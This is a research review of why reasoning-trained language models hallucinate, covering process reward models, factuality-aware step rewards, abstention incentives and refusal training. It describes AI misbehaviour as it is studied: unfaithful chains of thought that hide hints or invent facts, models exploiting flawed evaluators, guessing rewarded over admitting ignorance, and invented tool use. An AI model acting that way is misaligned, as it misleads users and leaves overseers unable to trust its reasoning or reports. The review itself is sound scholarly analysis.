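The outcome evaluator reduced trace errors almost as much as the process evaluator, although its training labels depended only on final answers. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The result seems unlikely to hold for facts, because an error such as "3 × 2 = 7" can be checked from the step alone, while a false statement such as "Watts was born in 1820" can't be checked without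 outside knowledge.

The researchers also used the evaluator's scores to decide when to abstain. When the system declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, the share of wrong answers among the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Out of every 100 problems, it avoided about 12 wrong answers and gave up about 18 right ones. The same rule cut errors about fivefold for the model that imitated people but only threefold for the answer-only model. This may be because the evaluator judges an answer more reliably when the steps leading to it are sound.

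### Step labels on a larger scale

Uesato and colleagues found that step labels barely improved final answers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) with models based on GPT-4, far more labels and the MATH dataset, whose problems are harder. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and, in most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current evaluator scored highly despite a wrong answer, because it must have misjudged at least one step in each.

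They used the evaluator only for best-of-N selection, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. A solution's score was the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. A solution with one step at 0.3 therefore scores at most 0.3.

The process evaluator picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It beat the outcome evaluator and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process evaluator picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome evaluator and 61.3% for majority voting.

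The two evaluators had trained on different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller evaluators on one set of solutions, labelled in different ways. Step labels, which came from their large process evaluator, again worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large evaluator than from a check of the final answer, probably because the large evaluator could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

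Lightman and colleagues think step labels help because they show where the mistake is. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning only that an attempt failed is not very informative. Lightman and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for why Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers. In the Lightman data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels.

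The paper presents process supervision as a way to reduce hallucination in multi-step reasoning, but nearly all of its evidence comes from mathematics. It states that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond that field.

### Labels from rollouts

*StepWiser* (2025) says that paying people to label every step is generally not feasible for larger and more varied datasets. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with rollouts, in which a second model, the completer, finishes the solution several times from a given step. Its hard rule counts the step as good if at least one completion is right, which is also how steps are labeled for the Q* algorithm. Its soft rule scores the step by the share of completions that are right.

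Math-Shepherd trained an evaluator to judge each step of a solution, labelling a step as good if at least one of eight completions from it reached the correct answer. When the evaluator chose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B to each of 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 45.3% for an outcome evaluator and 45.4% for majority voting. When used to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome evaluator raised it to 31.3%. The advantage over outcome supervision was small, at 1.7 percentage points in both tests.

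*Math-Shepherd* also compared its hard labels with human labels for 160 steps. With four completions per step, the two agreed 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, because a bad step had more chances to lead to the right answer by luck.

These labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the question about Watts and Terry, suppose a solution has already wrongly given Watts's birth year as 1820. If the next step gives 1850 for Terry, which is also wrong, nearly every completion will reach the correct answer of 30 years, and the step will get a score near 1. If the next step correctly gives 1847, nearly every completion will reach 27 years unless the completer corrects the earlier mistake, and the step will get a score near 0.

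A sample solution in the paper may show the same problem. The exam question is about a sequence that begins with 18 and increases by d with each term. The solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, when it should be 108 + 15d. The evaluator scored this step 0.85, and the solution ended in the right answer. The 30 may be only a misprint, but a high score for such a step would fit what the evaluator learned to predict.

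### How reliable step evaluators are

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* points out that papers use "process reward model" for two different things: a model that judges whether a step is correct, and a model that estimates the chance of eventual success. Only the first kind is meant to detect a false intermediate claim.

Rollout labels also depend on the completer. *SCAN* (2025) notes that an evaluator trained on them learns how likely that completer is to finish correctly. A weak completer can therefore give a sound step a bad label, and a strong one can recover from a bad step and give it a good label.

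*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive labels are least reliable when few completions succeeded. Suppose half of all steps are sound and lead to the right answer 80% of the time, while the other half are faulty and lead to it 10% of the time. With eight completions and the hard rule, nearly all sound steps and 57% of faulty ones get a positive label, so 36% of the positive labels are wrong. Nearly all steps with exactly one successful completion are faulty. Keeping the success rate as the label, or discarding positive labels where that rate is low, would avoid many of these errors.

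*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on a test of finding errors in solutions. The evaluator trained on human labels did best despite having the least data. One trained on another language model's judgments came second, and one trained on rollout labels did worst, although it had the most data. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reduced label noise in two stages, partly by using the evaluator's own confidence. This raised the evaluator's F1 score for judging steps by up to 27 percentage points over training on the noisy labels.

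An evaluator trained on good labels still only predicts whether a step is correct, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit the evaluator's flaws, as DeepSeek's did. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes having a program check each step, for instance by testing whether its output has the required form. This kind of check cannot establish a birth year, because a false year has the same form as a true one, so the evaluator needs a source to check facts.

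### Whether reasoning training increases hallucination

Li and Ng (2025) applied step supervision to factual questions in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. To test whether models hallucinate more after training for reasoning, they first compared pairs of models on TruthfulQA, a Chinese counterpart called HalluQA, and a version of HaluEval-QA in which the model chooses between two answers. Other language models judged the answers on the first two tests. The table gives the share of truthful or correct replies for three pairs.

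| Before → after reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |

Li and Ng conclude that reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning significantly increases hallucination. The drop from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence for this in the table. The distilled models learned by imitating about 800,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of their own, so their drops may have a different cause.

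Their HaluEval-QA scores are also hard to believe. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, scored 29.6%. Many of their replies were probably incomplete or in the wrong format, which would count as errors without being false claims. The two smaller models without reasoning training also scored below 50%. As a counterexample, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests in the same table, although the two models may differ in many other ways.

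Hu and colleagues report that researchers disagree on the question. One study they cover found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it.

To see where the errors came from, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA replies in which DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and DeepSeek-V3 was right. Most contained a mistake in the reasoning. The next most common problem was sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In some other replies, the model reached what it needed for the right answer, then continued reasoning and arrived at a wrong one.

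### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, and propose three mechanisms, one of which is unstable training. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. In the simplest policy-gradient method, only right answers change the model. If p is 1%, about 99 samples in 100 have no effect, and the remaining one causes a large change. Li and Ng describe the variance of these updates as extremely high when p is small. But in their formula the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5, so it is high at small p only relative to the average update. The standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times that average, or about ten times when p is 1%.

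They also argue that a model must keep trying varied answers to find the rare ones that earn a reward, and that this randomness leads to more false statements. But in their proof they assume, without showing that training produces this, that the model keeps a minimum probability for every untried answer. Hu and colleagues describe several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied.

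The last mechanism is that training can leave a model stuck on a confident error. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, it always earns 0, and the updates don't move it towards a different one. This explains how an existing error can survive training, but not why a model would make more errors afterward. The three mechanisms plausibly explain why answer-only rewards fail to remove false claims, but the paper does not test whether they caused the drop in its first experiment.

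### Checking each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng's remedy is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). It divides the reasoning trace into sentences, and a verifier compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

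Like GRPO, FSPO then calculates each trace's advantage over other traces for the same question. GRPO applies this advantage to every token in the trace, but FSPO reverses its sign for supported sentences in a below-average trace and for contradicted sentences in an above-average one.

The table works through three traces for the question about Watts and Terry, without GRPO's scaling. It assumes that the passages contain both birth years and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

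| Trace | Answer-only advantage | FSPO reward | FSPO advantage, birth years | FSPO advantage, stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1817, 1847, 30 years | +0.33 | 2.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1820, 1850, 30 years | +0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 1817, 1847, 20 years | −0.67 | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.67 |

Answer-only rewards reinforce the false years in the second trace and discourage the true ones in the third. FSPO does the reverse and still rewards the correct gap. With FSPO, the model can also learn from a question when all its answers are wrong, provided the passages support or contradict some of its sentences.

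The researchers trained each of three versions on 2,000 factual questions that require combining several facts, and on about 8,000 mathematics problems for which they rewarded only the final answer.

| Before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 65.2% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 73.2% → 89.4% |
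| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 77.5% → 86.2% |

All three models improved on every factual test and in mathematics. Some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general, or from learning to reply in the expected format, since all three models began below 50% on HaluEval-QA. To isolate the effect of the sentence scores, Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data with ordinary GRPO. FSPO did better on HaluEval-QA and on a set of mathematics problems throughout training. It also beat a version of GRPO that used the same combined reward but did not adjust for individual sentences. These comparisons are the most direct evidence here that step supervision can reduce factual errors, though their factual results come from one model and one multiple-choice test. Li and Ng did not measure whether the models learned to abstain.

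FSPO needs evidence for each factual question during training. The 2,000 questions came from datasets that already included relevant Wikipedia passages, but for most questions someone would have to find the passages first. The check covers only what the passages mention, so a detail they don't address scores 0 whether it is true or invented. The verifier is also a trained model, so it can make mistakes. Results on HaluEval-QA improved as the number of factual questions increased to 2,000, but were mediocre with 4,000 and 8,000.

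### Traces that don't explain the answer

Even if every sentence in a trace is true, the trace may not show how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the answer. To test this, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If later sentences no longer changed the answer, the model had probably already reached it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning and distinguishes it from traces that look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

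Another common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. If the hint makes the model switch to B but the trace gives only other reasons, the trace omits something that changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study tested only user-suggested answers on one exam, so the result may not extend to other kinds of hints. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

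Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful traces without adding hints. They tested 15 leading models, including some reasoning models, on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and sampled ten answers to each question. A model should answer yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, and if its errors on the other fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type.

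In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 63% of replies. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

Models also often changed the facts, for example by giving different release dates for the same film so that one answer would fit both questions. Such a trace contains confabulated facts that support an answer the model may have favoured from the start.

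The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. It was 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only systematic contradictions between paired questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it had a much larger thinking budget. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget but invented reasons to answer yes or no with the larger one. Zhao and colleagues had also found that longer thinking made some models abstain less and give more false answers.

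Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved what caused these contradictions. A change in wording may instead lead the model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer. They support their own explanation with the finding that the model's internal activations partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

Unfaithful traces may also be more common on questions where a model is likely to confabulate. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found them more often when the model's initial belief about the answer was weak. When the belief was strong, the model mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

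Step rewards can correct only what the model writes. In the film example, an evaluator with the true release date could mark the false date as an error. The trace about the salt flat is harder to correct because it begins with true statements about the two places' locations, and only the standard it then applies is wrong. An evaluator might accept that standard unless it also saw the trace for the reversed question. If a trace leaves out a hint that determined the answer, there may be no false sentence to penalize.

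Making the written steps true is still worthwhile, because readers may rely on them as much as on the answer. It may also improve the answer, since Gekhman and colleagues found that traces with false facts reached the correct answer somewhat less often than traces without them for the same question. But a model could learn to write true steps and then invent an answer, and Li and Ng found replies in which sound reasoning was followed by a wrong answer. Developers therefore need to reward the final answer separately, as FSPO does.

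## What training on right-or-wrong rewards does to confabulation

The usual reward for a final answer is 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. A model trained this way never gets a lower reward for inventing an answer than for saying it doesn't know.

### Why guessing pays

A guess that is right with probability p earns p on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing earns more whenever p is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 27 right and 9,973 wrong. If the ranking counts only right answers, that model ranks above one that always abstains.

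If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9, it is 90%. Even a penalty of 0.003 makes a blind guess at a birthday worse than abstaining, but guessing among five equally likely names would still be better than abstaining.

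In training, the reward takes effect through comparisons between answers. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question. One is a lucky guess, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

- lucky guess: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65
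- each wrong answer and each abstention: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

Training therefore makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the wrong answers. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. An abstention can never get a positive advantage under this reward. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, each of the three abstentions would instead get about +0.54.

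Lucky guesses can be common. If a model guesses eight times among ten equally likely names, at least one guess is right 57% of the time, compared with 2% for birthdays. Reinforcing a lucky guess teaches the model the correct answer to that question, but it may also make the model more inclined to guess on other questions, where it will usually be wrong.

A search guided by values learned from this reward has the same incentive, because abstaining has a value of 0, the lowest possible.

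### Why models guess before any rewards

Models also produce false statements before reinforcement learning begins. In the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and three co-authors argue that a model fitted to text will state some falsehoods even if all of the text is true. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, in which a program must tell true statements from false ones. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are random errors.

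Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that sorts statements badly in this way must also write falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid replies to a question and |E| is the number of false ones. For a birthday, the valid replies are the true date and "I don't know", and there are 364 false dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can't distinguish the true date from the false ones. The misclassified share is then close to one half, and the lower limit on the error rate is close to 1.

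The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the probability threshold and how often the training text does. Ordinary pretraining, the first stage of training, keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the text badly and have a large δ. The proof therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and later training can in principle remove the errors.

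According to the paper, a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many others the text missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

The exact bound is weaker because it also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%, minus δ. With 100 million examples, the term falls to 1.5 points. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two conclusions of an earlier version of this result. The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the share of missing facts is large enough, and the second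 is that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that share.

The paper also describes an error that reasoning does fix. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its trace, checked each letter and correctly counted one. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word in chunks of several letters, and spelling it out in the trace gets around that.

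### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. The OpenAI paper argues that the field's tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining is never the best reply, however unsure the model is. This also holds for models that reason or search the web. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give "I don't know" some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair reply that contains false claims.

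OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They affect models because developers choose training methods that raise the scores. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards makes the connection direct by using the score as the reward.

The paper proposes test instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the rule derived above in reverse. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

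Stating the target matters because the best behavior depends on it. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a cautious model scores better when the penalty is large, and a bold one scores better when it is small. If the instructions state the target, one model can do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Researchers can check whether a model adjusts by raising the target and measuring whether errors fall. The paper recommends adding these targets to the main benchmarks, including programming tests, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence among all the others.

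At a target of 0.5, such a penalty takes away 1 point for a wrong answer. Scored this way, the SimpleQA results of the two OpenAI models compared earlier average −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A model that always abstained would score 0 and beat both. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the test the models took had no such penalty, but it suggests that even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious of the two, guesses too often for that target.

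### Objections

Some researchers think better scoring can't eliminate hallucination. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) treats hallucination as an inevitable result of the transformer, the network design that most language models use. It relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function that might define the right answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if this proof is correct, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose hallucinations rather than eliminate them.

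OpenAI's paper gives a counterexample, a program that holds a fixed database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood. This conflicts with the proof by Xu and colleagues less than it seems to, because they define hallucination as any mismatch with the right answer, which would presumably include an abstention. Their proof also covers all computable systems, so it doesn't identify a flaw specific to transformers.

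A more serious objection is that the OpenAI paper does not measure how much the incentive matters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the OpenAI paper names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, without separating them experimentally. The 2026 paper proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply to each is different.

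Rewards based on human preferences can also favor guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models trained on these preferences learn to favor confident, fluent answers because raters do, and that using language models as graders makes this worse. Replacing an answer key with human ratings therefore might not help.

### Refusing unanswerable problems

The derivation implies that right-or-wrong rewards will make models abstain less. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by using PPO to train each of four open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. With every problem, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so this reply never earned a reward.

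They then gave the models problems that nobody could solve. Some came from UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people. Others came from SUM, a new set of competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. The rest came from SelfAware, which contains unanswerable questions from outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located.

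Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterward. One problem gives the average of a row of consecutive whole numbers after one has been erased. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with ordinary training assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits the description, but so does 7, the answer to the original problem.

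The researchers also trained versions in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training set, and only "I don't know" earned the reward on those problems. The table compares the two kinds of training. The first three columns of figures show refusals, and the last two show accuracy on answerable problems.

| Model, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | GSM8K | AMC 2023 |
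|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training set restored refusals in the three larger models and raised them far above their original level. The smallest model needed a 30% share. Accuracy fell modestly on the easy problems of GSM8K and more on the harder AMC competition problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

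Part of this loss may come from faulty training problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that only 87% were correct. The incorrect ones included problems that still had an answer. Rewarding "I don't know" on those problems teaches a model to give up on problems it could solve.

These results are the most direct evidence that the reward affects abstention, because the researchers trained the models themselves and changed only the problems. But they counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the exact words "I don't know" in the required format. A model that wrote "there is not enough information" would be counted as not refusing, so part of the measured drop in refusals may be due to differences in wording.

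The SelfAware results are harder to interpret because the tests included no answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would score close to 100% on SelfAware but be useless for questions about facts. The high scores therefore may not mean that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, as Shi and colleagues conclude.

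### Comparing training recipes

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models with versions that lacked reasoning training. It grouped the reasoning models by how they were trained. Some first learned to imitate long reasoning traces (a form of supervised fine-tuning) and then had reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Others had only the reinforcement learning, or only distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's traces. The table shows the share of right answers.

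| Recipe | Before → after | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
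| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
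| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, and distillation lowered the average of the two tests for every model. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that partial recipes increase it. Li and Ng had found that the full recipe increased hallucination in DeepSeek-R1, so its effect depends on the questions used to test it.

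The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe. The models with the full recipe are mostly their developers' main products, while those with only reinforcement learning are largely research demonstrations, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for these differences because they couldn't afford to train their own models.

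More importantly, the table shows accuracy, not how often models make false claims. The researchers also looked for flaw repetition, which can continue until the model runs out of space. When asked for a line from the series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation and never gave a final answer. The grading counts this like any other failure, although a user would see a long, repetitive trace and no answer.

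They also looked for answers that contradict the trace. In one case, a distilled model's trace showed uncertainty about who founded the Red Hot Peppers and ended with Freddie Keppard, but its final answer was Fred Hager. The paper gives Keppard as the right answer, although Jelly Roll Morton founded the band.

Another language model checked the wrong answers for repeated flaws and contradictions. It found repeated flaws in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong SimpleQA answers and contradictions in 4.6%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training recipe, the shares were 5.6% and 1.0%. A distilled model had repeated flaws in 17.9% of its wrong TriviaQA answers. These failures are more common in models with partial training recipes, but even for DeepMath-Zero they appear in less than a quarter of the wrong SimpleQA answers.

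The largest drops probably came partly from models using the wrong format or not finishing their answers. Every model was given three worked examples before each question to show how to reply, but the models trained on mathematics may have stopped following them. Forgetting facts is also unlikely to be why DeepMath-Zero lost a third of its correct TriviaQA answers. Its SimpleQA score rose slightly, and its weights changed on average less than 1/200 as much as those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which became more accurate.

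### Lost calibration and lost facts

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration. They asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as its confidence. When the same answer comes up eight times out of ten, a well-calibrated model should be right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

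The calibration gap shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with the full recipe. It grew from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone. It also grew in two distilled models, from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. A system can use agreement between repeated answers to decide whether to reply or abstain, and if the model is poorly calibrated, the system will more often trust a wrong answer.

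A further experiment can't support the claim that the partial recipes also remove information about uncertainty from the models' internal activations. Nine of the ten accuracy figures reported for the probe are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which looks like a copying error.

Distillation may cause false answers in a way unrelated to rewards. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 8,000 questions the models could already answer and 8,000 they couldn't. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the new facts, its accuracy on other questions it could answer before training fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. There was no such drop when the training set included only questions it could already answer.

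The new facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy's output probabilities reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2. Reasoning traces from a much larger model probably contain many facts that a small model never learned, so distillation could cause the same damage. But Kaplan and colleagues trained on short answers and ordinary instructions, not reasoning traces.

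### Calling tools that don't exist

Models can also confabulate about what they have done. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied false claims about tools, which are programs that a model can call, for example to look up the weather. They wrote requests that each required a particular one of 296 tools, and then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one test and only an unsuitable one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that the necessary tool was missing. Another language model judged how often the tested model invented a tool or misused the unsuitable one.

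The main experiment compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both trained to use tools with the same tasks, rewards and settings. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write a reasoning trace first. The last column shows the average reward on new tool-use tasks.

| Version | No tool available | Unsuitable tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
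| Trained without a trace | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a trace | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied more closely to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is well controlled in most respects, but the version with a trace also reached a higher reward, which shows that it learned much more from its training. It may have invented tools more often because training had given it a stronger habit of using tools. Comparing the two versions at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

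However, overfitting to tool use can't be the whole explanation, because the same model also invented tools more often after GRPO training on GSM8K, which involves no tools. The tool-trained model also did not simply become worse at following instructions. Its score on one instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on an independent test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

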